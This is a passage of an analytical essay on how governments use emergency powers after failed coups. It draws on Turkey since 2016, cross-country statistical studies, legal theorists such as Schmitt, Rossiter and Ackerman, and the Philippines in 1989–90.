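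Those 2,659 people are about 2 per cent of the 127,102 convicted over alleged Gülen links, although not all of those convictions depended on ByLock. Mustafa Yeneroğlu, an independent member of parliament, has called for a law allowing retrials for everyone convicted on this basis. Without such a law, people who never applied to Strasbourg have to rely on the Turkish courts that rejected Baş's complaint.

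### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economist Robert Higgs gave a general explanation of why crises leave governments stronger. He studied the United States from the depression of the 1890s to the Cold War and divided the course of a crisis into five stages: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. Government shrinks during retrenchment but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, which is why Higgs compared the process to a ratchet.

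American federal spending followed this pattern, rising from about 10 per cent of national output in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944 and falling to about 11 per cent in 1948. But Higgs cared more about the range of decisions that officials may make for other people. Laws, agencies and court precedents from one crisis remain available for the next. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act during the First World War, and in 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks in peacetime. Higgs also argued that after people live with a wartime rule for several years, they find it less strange, and some come to depend on it.

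Higgs compares the outcome with the path the country was already on, so it is not enough to show that Erdoğan had more power in 2018 than in 2015. He was gathering power before the coup attempt and had long wanted an executive presidency, but the AKP lacked the 330 votes in parliament needed to call a referendum on one. In October 2016 Devlet Bahçeli, whose nationalist party had opposed the idea, offered to help, and his party's votes made the referendum possible. Bahçeli might have changed sides anyway, but the timing suggests that the coup attempt mattered.

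Turkey also gave up some of its emergency powers. The limit on police custody fell from 30 days to 14 during the emergency and to 12 after it, and the provision allowing longer custody expired in 2022. The government stopped dismissing people by list in 2018 and lost its special dismissal power in 2022. These powers had end dates, and the government accepted an earlier end date when the opposition made an issue of the 2023 elections. The powers to replace mayors and ban gatherings had no end date, and the government kept them. The way the government drafted its laws explains more of this than the gradual change in beliefs that Higgs describes.

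Some emergencies have ended without permanently expanding government power. Higgs's example is the depression of the 1890s, when President Grover Cleveland's administration and the Supreme Court opposed a larger role for government, and the crisis caused little lasting growth in it. In October 1970 Canada invoked its War Measures Act after separatists in Quebec kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Police arrested nearly 500 people and never charged most of them. A temporary law replaced the wartime powers in December and expired the following April. In 1988 parliament replaced the War Measures Act with a narrower law, so the government ended up with less emergency power than it had before the kidnappings.

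In April 1961, generals in Algiers rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle, and he took full powers under Article 16 of the French constitution, which set no time limit. The revolt collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept the powers for five months before giving them up. In October 1962, two months after gunmen almost killed him, voters approved his plan for a directly elected president. This strengthened the presidency, but through a separate vote held after he had given up his Article 16 powers.

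France's next long emergency, which the government declared after the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, ended more like Turkey's. The French parliament extended it six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, a new law had made versions of several emergency powers, including police searches and restrictions on suspects' movements, part of ordinary law. The law set an end date for the most controversial of these powers, but parliament postponed that date and made the powers permanent in 2021.

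## What cross-country studies have measured

Emergencies left governments with lasting powers in Turkey and France but not in Canada. A few cases cannot show which outcome is typical, so political scientists have compared many countries. Some researchers tracked dictators who survived coup attempts, and others tracked democracies that declared emergencies.

### How much power dictators gain

Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, using an existing dataset that scores each ruler's personalism every year. The score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a statistical model that combines eight signs. Four concern the security forces: whether the ruler personally controls the security apparatus, has his own paramilitary force, promotes officers for loyalty, and arrests or kills officers without trial. The other four concern civilian politics, including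 whether he alone appoints high officials and whether he has founded a party to support him.

They ran their tests on two lists of coups, with 139 failed coups from Powell and Thyne's list and 176 from the Colpus dataset. The lists overlap only partly, so a result that appears with both is less likely to depend on how one team classified doubtful events.

A dictator's score rises by 0.009 on average in a year without a coup attempt, and by 0.06, more than six times as much, when he survives one. But dictators who face coups may differ from those who do not, so Timoneda and colleagues also compared each ruler with himself over the three years before and after the attempt. They controlled for military spending, oil income, national income per person and economic growth.

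In this comparison, the predicted score falls from 0.385 three years before the coup attempt to 0.36 one year before it. It is 0.366 at the time of the attempt, rises 36 per cent to 0.497 two years later, and then levels off. The average for all dictatorships in the data is 0.48, so a typical survivor goes from well below average to slightly above it.

Timoneda and colleagues illustrate the change with individual rulers.

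| Ruler | Failed coup | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houari Boumédiène, Algeria | 1967 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Siaka Stevens, Sierra Leone | 1971 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq (then deputy to Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr) | 1973 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Mathieu Kérékou, Benin | 1975 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Vladimir Putin's score rose from 0.54 to 0.61 over the 2000s, a decade in which he faced no coup attempt. The four rulers in the table all gained more than the average survivor, as expected of cases chosen to illustrate an argument. Kérékou, for example, had shared power with a group of junior officers since a coup in 1972. After one of them led a failed assault in January 1975, he eliminated his popular interior minister, made himself head of a new sole legal party and built up a presidential guard trained by North Korea.

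The scores are yearly, so they cannot show how many weeks a ruler needs to take power. Sierra Leone's score does not rise until 1972, although Stevens made most of his changes within a month of the attack in March 1971. Timoneda and colleagues repeated the analysis on yearly data in their *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*. Depending on the model, the average score was 0.07 to 0.12 higher in the two years after a failed coup than in the two years before.

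### Was the failed coup the cause?

Timoneda and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the coup attempt, which a before-and-after comparison cannot establish. They used a synthetic control, an artificial comparison group that an algorithm builds by weighting real cases until, together, they match the studied group before the event. They studied 23 rulers who had survived a coup attempt and had no successful coup within three years of it. The comparison cases were 39 periods of rule that included a successful coup but no failed one, and the researchers gave each an imaginary failed coup.

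The study compared rulers who survived a coup attempt with rulers who fell to one. Luck often decides whether a coup succeeds, so both were probably in similar danger. The two groups' scores moved together before the failed coup, real or imaginary. Twelve months after it, the survivors' score was 0.06 higher.

This is better evidence of cause than the simple averages, but it relies on coups succeeding or failing largely by luck. If some rulers fell because they were bad at controlling their colleagues, they would probably have gained less power even if they had survived, so the comparison would exaggerate the effect of surviving. Weighting the comparison group to match the survivors' earlier scores does not ensure that it matches their skill.

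Timoneda and colleagues also found that, on average, rulers' power was not already rising before the coup attempts. This makes it less likely that the attempts were just reactions to power grabs already under way, although a yearly score would not capture a ruler's plans. Boumédiène had stopped convening Algeria's ruling council six months before Zbiri sent tanks against him.

Personalism scores do not rise after other violent events as they do after failed coups. After a failed assassination attempt, the average score falls sharply and then recovers slowly. After a civil war starts, it falls slightly and then returns to its previous level. If rulers could use any attack as a pretext for taking more power, scores should have risen here too. The result fits the theory that a failed coup helps a ruler by exposing his rivals inside the regime.

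### Which powers grow, and for how long

The increase is mostly in the security forces. The combined score for the four security signs rises clearly after a failed coup, even when Timoneda and colleagues leave out purges of officers. The combined score for the four civilian signs also rises, but by too little to rule out chance. The appendix also gives an estimate for each sign. In the table, "clear" means that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time (the usual threshold for statistical significance), and "weak" means between 5 and 10 per cent of the time.

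| Sign of personal rule | Change, Powell and Thyne's list | Change, Colpus |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes officers for loyalty (scored 0 to 2) | 0.160, clear | 0.235, clear |
| Arrests or kills officers without trial | 0.076, clear | 0.160, clear |
| Has his own paramilitary force | 0.037, not significant | 0.067, weak |
| Personally controls the security apparatus | 0.098, not significant | 0.087, not significant |
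| Alone fills high offices | 0.124, clear | 0.099, clear |
| Has founded a support party | 0.066, weak | 0.072, weak |
| Alone picks the party's executive | −0.002, not significant | −0.031, not significant |
| Party executive is absent or a rubber stamp | 0.057, not significant | 0.016, not significant |

For every sign except promotion, a change of 0.10 means the sign is present about ten percentage points more often after a failed coup than before. Promotion for loyalty has the largest numbers partly because its scale is longer. Rulers most clearly gain control over who holds army posts and high office. There is much less evidence that they take over the party's institutions in the same period.

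The evidence on new paramilitary forces is surprisingly thin, given how much Stevens relied on one. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym, 2025) uses new data on counterbalancing, which means splitting the security forces so that one part can stop another from staging a coup. It compares how the forces changed in dictatorships after failed coups with how they changed elsewhere, and finds a statistically significant but moderate increase in counterbalancing. Building an armed force takes money and years of recruitment, so it is much slower than dismissing a general.

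Evidence that the gains last is weaker than evidence that they happen. When Timoneda and colleagues included every year of each ruler's time in office, the estimated effect shrank. Their eight estimates from the yearly data with controls range from 0.045 to 0.063. None is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and only two are significant at the 10 per cent level.

Part of the reason may be that dictators who never face a coup attempt also gain power, at nearly 0.01 a year. At that rate, an extra 0.05 is a head start of five or six years. The gap between survivors and other rulers could therefore narrow because the others catch up, even if survivors keep all the power they gained, or because some survivors lose power again. The long-run estimates cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so they are poor evidence on whether the change is permanent.

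### Ministers and repression

Dictators also dismiss civilians after a failed coup. Laure Bokobza and four colleagues followed the careers of more than 23,000 cabinet members and summarised their findings in *The Morning After* on the JOP Blog. In the year after a failed coup, dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet compared with years without an attempt, or two to three more ministers in a cabinet of 25.

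The dictators were more likely to remove defence and foreign ministers, vice-presidents and deputy prime ministers, especially those who were new or did not belong to the ruler's party. They were no more likely than in an ordinary year to remove a loyal veteran with a minor ministry.

Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reran the analysis and got exactly the same results. The main findings also held under nearly all the other statistical methods they tried. The effect on cabinets stopped being statistically significant in the model with the most controls, after they added measures of how far the ruler had already divided his armed forces to prevent a coup. They still judged the original findings robust. The results suggest that dictators do purge their cabinets after failed coups, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

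A ruler can deal with officials he no longer trusts without purging them. In 1960 the commander of Ethiopia's Imperial Guard helped lead a coup against Emperor Haile Selassie, and the main conspirators were officials the emperor had promoted to modernise his government. Good Authority's *After Guinea-Bissau's failed coup attempt, expect the government to reshuffle political elites* uses the careers of Ethiopian officials over 34 years to argue that rulers may move people between posts instead of purging widely. An official who loses his followers by moving to another province may be as harmless as one who has lost his job, but a count of dismissals would not include him.

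Ordinary people suffer after coups, as well as officials. Curtice and Arnon (2020), in *Deterring threats and settling scores*, studied physical integrity rights, which protect people from torture, political imprisonment, disappearance and killing by the state. In data from 1980 to 2015, governments respected these rights less after both successful and failed coups, and the retaliation lasted longer after failed ones. Curtice and Arnon attribute this to the government's trouble identifying its opponents.

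This seems to contradict Timoneda and colleagues, who argue that a ruler learns who his enemies are from a failed coup. Both can be right, because the ruler learns which officers brought out their troops, but not which other officers, civil servants or citizens hoped they would win. He can purge the officers who took part within weeks, but may spend years searching for their sympathizers. Turkey's government arrested soldiers on the night of the coup attempt and was still prosecuting alleged Gülen supporters a decade later.

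### Whether failed coups change a country's direction

Thyne and Powell's estimate that a failed coup doubles the chance of democracy shows why this kind of statistic needs caution. They tested whether dictatorships with a failed coup in the past three years were more likely to become democracies. They counted a country as democratic once it reached +6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to +10. A country reaches that score at the end of a transition that may have begun years earlier.

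Powell and colleagues use Mali to illustrate the problem. In March 1991, after security forces had killed around 300 protesters, soldiers removed President Moussa Traoré and began preparing for elections. In July, another group of officers attempted a coup because they opposed handing power to civilians, but they failed. Mali elected a president in 1992. The model therefore counted the July attempt as a possible cause of democracy, although the plotters had been trying to prevent it.

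The result also depends on the measure of democracy. The thirteen transitions that Powell and colleagues re-examined come from Polity, but they count 23 under another well-known measure. With so few events, a handful of doubtful classifications can produce or remove an effect.

Powell and colleagues conclude that failed coups usually reinforce the direction in which a country was already moving. They base this on case studies of African countries that became democratic after a failed coup, with Kenya as an example of the opposite. Tracing these cases let them establish the order of events, which the model had missed, but they did not measure how often failed coups have this effect. They also chose most of the cases because democracy followed, so the cases cannot show how common that outcome is.

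Timoneda and colleagues' figures suggest that failed coups do more than reinforce existing trends. On average, personalism was falling slightly before the coup attempts and then rose steeply. But an average can combine rulers who were gathering power with others who were sharing it, and a regime can become less personal without moving towards democracy.

Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) argue in *Clouds with silver linings* that coups make both democratic and autocratic change more likely. Because these changes go in opposite directions, the average effect could be small even if most coups had large effects. For a country that has just survived a coup attempt, the range of possible outcomes may matter more than the average.

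### States of emergency and democratic decline

All the measurements of personalism and cabinet purges come from dictatorships. For democracies, the most relevant evidence concerns states of emergency. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The 2020 edition, *Autocratization by Decree*, covers the same countries and years but gives a figure of 75 per cent, so the estimate depends on how the researchers set up the analysis.

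*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) describes a study that measured democratic decline using ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, collected by the Varieties of Democracy Institute in Sweden. The ratings contain 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. The study matched these cases with two sources of data on declared emergencies and allowed for factors such as economic development and inequality.

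The percentages are relative. If two in every hundred democracies began to decline in an ordinary year, a 75 per cent increase would raise that to three and a half, and more than 96 would still show no decline. The figure of two is invented, but decline is rare enough in practice that most emergencies do not lead to it.

When an emergency coincided with a significant decline, the democracy eventually collapsed in 86 per cent of cases. Lührmann and Rooney describe such periods as lethal. The figure is stronger evidence of the danger of serious decline than of the danger of emergencies, because democracies that decline without an emergency may also often collapse.

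The association may exist because emergencies do the damage themselves, by letting governments rule by decree and detain their critics. But a rebellion or an economic collapse may cause both the emergency and the decline. A ruler who already intends to weaken parliament may also declare an emergency to help do it. Hugo Chávez used a legislative emergency in 1999 to help rewrite Venezuela's constitution, three years before the coup attempt against him. In Turkey, the government had been taking control of the courts since at least 2014.

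The title of Lührmann and Rooney's 2019 paper compares a state of emergency to a fever. An emergency may be a symptom of a democracy already in serious trouble, and it may also speed up the decline. Controlling for development and inequality does little to separate symptom from cause, because neither measures a ruler's intentions.

Part of the association may also come from how experts rate democracies. A government that bans demonstrations and closes newspapers under an emergency is less democratic by definition while the restrictions last. If it lifts them a year later, the ratings may show a decline that was only temporary. To learn whether emergencies do permanent damage, researchers would have to look at ratings from several years after the emergencies end.

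Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found that in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies over domestic man-made events, which would include a coup attempt, were associated with democratic decline, while emergencies over natural disasters were not. This may be because a human enemy, unlike a flood, gives the government an excuse to act against its opponents, or because the conflict that led to the emergency itself weakens democracy. Peltz also found abuse less likely where courts, opposition parties and the emergency provisions themselves constrained the government.

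Counts of declared emergencies also miss governments that get similar powers without declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government in India had the president issue so many orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Turkey after July 2018 would be another example, because provincial governors and ministers kept powers from the emergency. A study that treats such countries as having no emergency would tend to underestimate the harm these powers do.

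### The missing evidence on democracies after failed coups

No study here isolates what happens when an elected government survives a coup attempt and then declares an emergency. Timoneda and colleagues cover failed coups, but only in dictatorships, and their eight signs don't include whether the ruler declared an emergency or weakened the courts. Lührmann and Rooney cover democracies, but count emergencies of every kind. Their results therefore can't be combined to predict that an emergency after a failed coup makes democratic decline 75 per cent more likely, or that an elected president gains a third more power in two years.

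Turkey's experience is consistent with the statistical findings but contributed little to them. Timoneda and colleagues' data end in 2010, and Lührmann and Rooney's end in 2016, less than six months after Turkey's emergency began.

The gap will be hard to fill because there are few cases. The Colpus data include 176 failed coup attempts against dictatorships since 1946. Counting both failures and successes, dictatorships faced nearly three times as many attempts as other governments did. If the same ratio holds for failed attempts alone, other governments survived roughly sixty, and only some of those governments were democratic or declared an emergency.

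Researchers would also need to study elected governments that survived a coup attempt without declaring an emergency, to separate the effect of the emergency from that of the attempt. Venezuela after 2002 is one such case. Its government still took control of the highest court, but more slowly than Turkey's government moved. This fits the view that an emergency mainly speeds up aggrandizement, but two countries are too few to test it.

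## Whether wide emergency powers are justified, and what limits have held

There is little statistical evidence on elected governments after failed coups, so the dispute over granting them wide emergency powers relies on theory and single cases. Legal theorists have argued about such powers for a century, mostly with war, civil unrest or terrorism in mind. They disagree about whether law can restrain a government in a crisis and, if it can, who should do the restraining.

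### Restoring the old order or founding a new one

The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined dictatorship as state power that ignores legal constraints to overcome an abnormal situation, such as war or civil unrest. His short article *Dictatorship* (1926) divides it into two types. A commissarial dictator receives his powers under an existing constitution and suspends parts of the law to restore normal conditions. A sovereign dictator acts when the old legal system has gone and uses his power to create a new one. Schmitt's examples of the sovereign type include the French National Assembly of 1848 and the German assembly that wrote the Weimar constitution of 1919.

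The Venice Commission's objection to permanent changes by decree amounts to a demand that emergency rule stay commissarial, meaning temporary and meant to preserve the existing constitutional order. Suharto's did not, since he used an order to protect Sukarno's government as authority to replace it with a regime he called the New Order.

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the German president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public safety, use the army and suspend seven basic rights. He had to withdraw a measure if parliament, the Reichstag, demanded it. Lawmakers were supposed to pass a further law to set out the details and limits, but Schmitt noted in 1926 that they had not. In 1923 the national government used the article against the state of Saxony, where a military commander stopped the state parliament from meeting and a government commissioner dismissed ministers.

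The parliamentary veto failed in July 1930, when the Reichstag voted to cancel an emergency decree on public finances and President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a similar decree. On 28 February 1933, the day after an arson attack on the Reichstag building, Hindenburg suspended basic rights by decree at the request of Hitler's government. The decree was based on Article 48, which was meant to protect the constitution, but it stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.

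Schmitt doubted that law could prevent this. In a 1922 book he argued that nobody can foresee the next emergency or what it will take to end it, so a constitution can at most name the person who decides. For him, the sovereign was whoever could suspend the law and then restore order by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* gives the objection that many democracies have a legal order even though nobody in them can suspend the whole of it. Law can also limit emergency powers without anyone foreseeing the next crisis, for example by forbidding decrees that impose a lifetime ban on state employment.

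Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents. Scholars still disagree about whether his earlier theory can be separated from these actions.

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter wanted to keep commissarial dictatorship and make it safe. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he compared how Germany, France, Britain and the United States had governed in crises, and concluded that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the life of the nation is at stake. His model was the Roman Republic, where the two consuls could appoint a dictator for up to six months. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had a reason not to appoint a dictator unless the danger was real. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries and none stayed beyond the limit, according to *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an essay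 by the American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman.

Rossiter called constitutional dictatorship "a dangerous thing" and set eleven conditions for it. For instance, the person who will hold the power should not decide when it begins or ends, and no measure should have permanent effects. Turkey's government broke both conditions, since Erdoğan chaired the cabinet that declared the emergency and the government dismissed people for life. Rossiter left open who would enforce his conditions against a government that ignored them. The Roman rule against self-appointment needed no separate enforcer, but Ackerman doubts that a modern democracy could copy it, because few voters would want to replace an experienced leader with a temporary one during a crisis.

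### Whether judges and legislators should defer

After the attacks of September 2001, the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Accommodating emergencies* (2003) that power should move from legislatures and courts to the executive during an emergency, and that judges should allow measures they would otherwise strike down. They contrasted this accommodation view with strict enforcement, under which judges apply the same rules as always, although a real emergency gives the government a stronger argument under those rules. They later proposed that judges uphold an emergency measure whenever the government has any rational basis for it.

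Posner and Vermeule accept that officials may misuse emergency powers for political gain, but they think the gain in security is worth that risk. They also reject two common reasons for thinking that governments do especially badly in emergencies. One is that frightened people support unwise laws. The other is the ratchet Higgs described, in which executive power rises in an emergency and does not fall back afterward. They object that nobody has identified a mechanism that would cause this, and they think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power. In *Emergencies and political change*, a reply to a critic, they add that an emergency can free a government from paralysis and lead to good reforms.

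*Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) suggests several ways emergency powers may become part of ordinary government. Courts apply rulings made in an emergency to later, ordinary cases. Officials also get used to the powers, as Israeli ministers did when they issued emergency orders to end strikes because this was easier than negotiating. In Ireland, police used powers meant for terrorism against ordinary crime, judges accepted it, and the legislature then wrote the practice into the criminal code. A US Senate inquiry in 1974 found nearly 470 emergency laws still in force, some dating from the 1930s. The mechanism was even simpler in Turkey, where each decree that parliament approved became a law with no end date.

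Posner and Vermeule's argument also assumes that the executive is defending the same constitution as the judges, which may be in doubt after a failed coup. American federal judges have life tenure, so they are at least free not to defer to a president. When Turkey's Constitutional Court stopped reviewing decrees, two of its former members were in jail, and outsiders could not tell whether the remaining judges had been persuaded or intimidated.

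The American record partly supports both sides. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. By the 1980s almost no constitutional scholar defended the ruling, and in 1988 Congress compensated the survivors. The country corrected itself, as the accommodation view predicts, but the people it had detained waited more than forty years for compensation. Ackerman adds that this slow recovery works only if serious emergencies are rare. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, proposes a middle course in which courts stop deferring to officials if there is reason to think they are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it.

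### When the exception becomes the rule

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben rejects the debate's assumption that emergencies interrupt normal government and then end. He argues that the state of exception, in which a government suspends the law in order to protect it, now tends to become the dominant way of governing. He traces this change to a decree of Napoleon's in 1811, after which French lawyers distinguished a military state of siege from a "fictitious or political" one, which a government could declare without an actual siege. During the world wars, such measures spread to all the countries that fought.

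After Turkey's state of emergency ended in July 2018, provincial governors could still ban gatherings. Egypt's 2014 constitution required two-thirds of parliament to approve extending an emergency, but from 2017 the president got around this by letting each emergency lapse and declaring a new one a few days later.

Agamben is less useful for explaining why Canada's government gave up its emergency powers in 1971 and the country ended up with a narrower emergency law. Some constitutional limits on emergencies have clearly worked better than others, but the choice of limits would hardly matter if, as he argues, exception and normal rule had already merged. *The exemplary exception*, a critique in the journal Radical Philosophy, argues that Agamben accepts Schmitt's central claims about political judgment and so cannot turn his history into practical guidance.

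### Breaking the law openly

Gross agrees with Agamben that emergency and normality are hard to keep apart. He concludes that if every legal emergency power will eventually spread into ordinary law, it is safer not to create such powers. In his view, an official who believes that the country's safety requires an illegal act should instead break the law, say so publicly, and leave the public to judge.

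Gross's example is a suspect who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and refuses to say where. Gross would keep an absolute ban on torture. He expects the police would torture the suspect anyway, and he wants them to admit it afterwards instead of denying it or asking a judge for permission beforehand. The public could then prosecute the officers, force them to resign, or approve what they did, for example through a law protecting them from punishment. Since officers cannot know in advance how the public will respond, they have a reason to hold back unless the danger is extreme. The ban would also stay in place even if the public approved.

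Ackerman objects that lawlessness may escalate once officials treat it as a virtue. They would seek approval while the public was still frightened, and they could prolong the fear to get it.

Another difficulty is that Gross's plan relies on officials not knowing how they will later be judged, and a government can remove that uncertainty. Turkey's government used its decrees to free officials from liability while the purge was still going on, so those who carried it out had little to fear from a later judgment. Gross also wants the public to judge the illegal act through free elections in which it is a major issue. Turkish voters had a referendum in 2017 and elections in 2018, but both took place under the emergency that they would have been judging.

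### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman wants legislators to be the main check on emergency powers, rather than judges or voters after the fact. Under his proposal, the executive could act alone for at most a week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks if it is not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, his "supermajoritarian escalator" would require 60 per cent for the next two months, 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent for every later two-month extension.

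A governing party can normally renew an emergency with its own votes, but the escalator's rising threshold means it soon needs some opposition votes too. Ackerman expects a president who knows this to use the powers more carefully from the start. He also expects some legislators to vote yes early on, when fear is highest, and to cite those votes in their defense when they later vote no.

The government would also have a stronger reason to hide its abuses, because it could lose the votes it needs if they became known. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents, and have the opposition lead a public inquiry when the emergency ends. He would also have the state compensate people it had detained without good reason.

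Poland's constitution has a simpler rule, a fixed limit of ninety days plus a single extension of sixty, but Ackerman thinks that a government still facing a real danger on day 151 would break the law. South Africa has a two-step version of his idea. Its parliament can approve an emergency and the first extension by simple majority, but every later extension needs 60 per cent of all members. Twelve years before the coup attempt in Turkey, Ackerman named it among the countries whose rules made an indefinite emergency a real possibility, because a simple majority could renew it every time.

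Ackerman's escalator requires a larger legislative majority each time emergency powers are renewed. He designed it for terrorist attacks, which he thinks can kill many people without replacing the government. He accepts that much wider powers may be plausible against a conspiracy to overthrow the state. A coup attempt is such a conspiracy while it lasts. But the Turkish attempt was over in a night, and the government then faced frightened citizens and a possible second strike, which is the situation he designed the escalator for.

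Other critics think he concedes too much. His plan would let the police detain people without even reasonable suspicion, and the American lawyer David Cole argues in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that political checks cannot make that acceptable. The people detained in such a sweep usually belong to a minority, so even 80 per cent of a legislature may include few people who would speak for them.

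### The escalator applied to Turkey

Turkey's parliament approved the state of emergency on 21 July 2016 by 346 votes to 115, according to Bianet and Daily Sabah's *Turkey's Parliament formally approves state of emergency motion* (2016). *More Arrests In Turkey As State Of Emergency Takes Effect* gives 356 votes in favour, but this is probably a slip, since it would require 471 voters and the other two reports count 461. Parliament had 550 seats (DW, *Turkey suspends European Convention on Human Rights*, 2016).

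The result depends on whether the percentages are shares of all members, as in South Africa, or of votes cast. Support was 346 of 550 members (62.9 per cent), or 346 of 461 votes cast (75.1 per cent). The table assumes that the first vote covers two months and that every later vote would have gone the same way.

| Vote | Share needed | Would extend the emergency to | All members (62.9%) | Votes cast (75.1%) |
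|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2016 | More than 50% | 21 September 2016 | Passes | Passes |
| First renewal | 60% | 21 November 2016 | Passes | Passes |
| Second renewal | 70% | 21 January 2017 | Fails | Passes |
| Third renewal | 80% | 21 March 2017 | Not reached | Fails |

The emergency would have ended on 21 November 2016 if parliament counted all members, and on 21 January 2017 if it counted votes cast. If the first vote had covered three months, each date would be one month later. The emergency actually lasted until July 2018, 17 to 20 months longer.

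Counting all members treats an absent member as a vote against, and 89 members were absent. If only votes cast were counted, the government's share would have fallen below 70 per cent if 34 of the absent members had come and voted no. An opposition that knew about the threshold would have made sure they did, so the two counts would probably have given the same result. South Africa's 60 per cent rule would have made no difference, because it would have required 330 votes and the government had 346.

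Under every version, the emergency would have lapsed before the constitutional referendum of April 2017, but the government could have declared another one. Ackerman allows for this by lowering the threshold again after an emergency ends, in two-month steps and at the pace it rose. With the support it had in July, the government could have met the lower threshold after two months and timed a new emergency to cover the vote, though it would at least have had to explain what new danger had appeared.

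The escalator would have come too late for most of the purge and for the decree on replacing mayors, because both came while a simple majority would still have been enough. Parliament could still have made the decrees permanent by simple majority. A rising threshold limits how long a government can use emergency powers, but a second rule is needed to make the measures taken under those powers expire too.

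A legislature can also hold the power to end an emergency at once. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024, banned political activity and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. The constitution obliged him to lift martial law if a majority of all members demanded it, and within hours 190 of the 300 members had got into the building and voted to demand it. When the Reichstag used a similar power in 1930, it failed because the president dissolved it, which a South Korean president cannot do to the assembly. The vote also needed protection, which the Israel Democracy Institute credits to large crowds, the parliament's own staff and some hesitation among the security forces.

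### How the wording of emergency clauses matters

About 90 per cent of the world's constitutions contain rules for emergencies. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared these rules across countries in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018). They used six elements of the rules to build an index of how much power each constitution gives the executive, and sorted the constitutions into six types.

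In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Mahdi Khesali checked whether governments had obeyed these rules. They judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or 13 per cent, unlawful. Governments were more likely to break the rules after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocratic governments did so more often than democratic ones.

Among emergencies over domestic events, unlawful declarations were also more common where the constitution lists more grounds for declaring one. This is surprising, because a longer list should make it easier to stay within the law. Easy access to emergency powers may make officials casual about the remaining conditions, such as deadlines and parliamentary votes. Alternatively, politicians who are inclined to abuse emergencies may write permissive clauses, in which case the wording would reflect their intentions more than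 it causes the violations.

In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that permissive clauses again raised the risk of unlawful emergencies during the pandemic, but that these emergencies were now substantially more likely in democracies. Countries with stronger rule of law were also at higher risk. Governments used to obeying the law may have had less practice with emergency rules, and many constitutions did not list epidemics as grounds for an emergency.

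Wide emergency powers do not seem to save lives either. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found that, in natural disasters of the same severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

These results favour short lists of grounds for an emergency and demanding procedures. They are less informative about failed coups, because nearly every emergency clause would cover an armed attack on the government. Turkey's clause was already fairly narrow, but the government exceeded its limits because parliament and the courts did not stop it.

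### The Philippines, 1989–90

In December 1989, rebel soldiers bombed the presidential palace in Manila and occupied part of the city's business district. It was the most serious of several attempts to overthrow President Corazon Aquino. The fighting lasted more than a week and killed about a hundred people. American jets flew over the rebels' air bases to keep their planes on the ground. Aquino declared a national emergency on 6 December.

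Under the 1987 constitution she could not give herself emergency powers. Its drafters had lived under Ferdinand Marcos, who declared martial law in 1972 and ruled by decree. They allowed only Congress to grant such powers, by law, for a limited period and a stated purpose. The powers end when Congress next adjourns, unless Congress withdraws them sooner, so nobody has to vote to end them or risk blame for doing so.

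Congress passed Republic Act 6826 on 20 December. It let Aquino act against hoarding, set maximum prices, ration fuel and electricity, and temporarily take over private utilities. These powers dealt with the economic disruption that followed the fighting and had little to do with finding plotters. The act did not let her dismiss judges, close newspapers or detain people without charge, so it gave her no such powers to keep when it lapsed in 1990.

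The courts also kept working. In February 1990 the police arrested Senator Juan Ponce Enrile, a former defence minister and a leading opponent of Aquino, on a charge that combined rebellion with murder and so ruled out bail. In June the Supreme Court followed a 1956 precedent, held that the law recognised no such combined crime, and let him remain free on bail. Later that year Congress passed a permanent law that made staging a coup a separate crime with a heavy sentence, but it applied only to future plotters.

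Aquino did not run in the 1992 election and left office that year. It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the constitution. She had built her career on opposing Marcos's emergency rule, and she had survived the coup attempt with foreign help and the support of generals she could not easily defy. Like Stevens in Sierra Leone, she was weak when it ended, but unlike him she faced an independent Congress and a court that had not been purged.

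### Brazil, 2023

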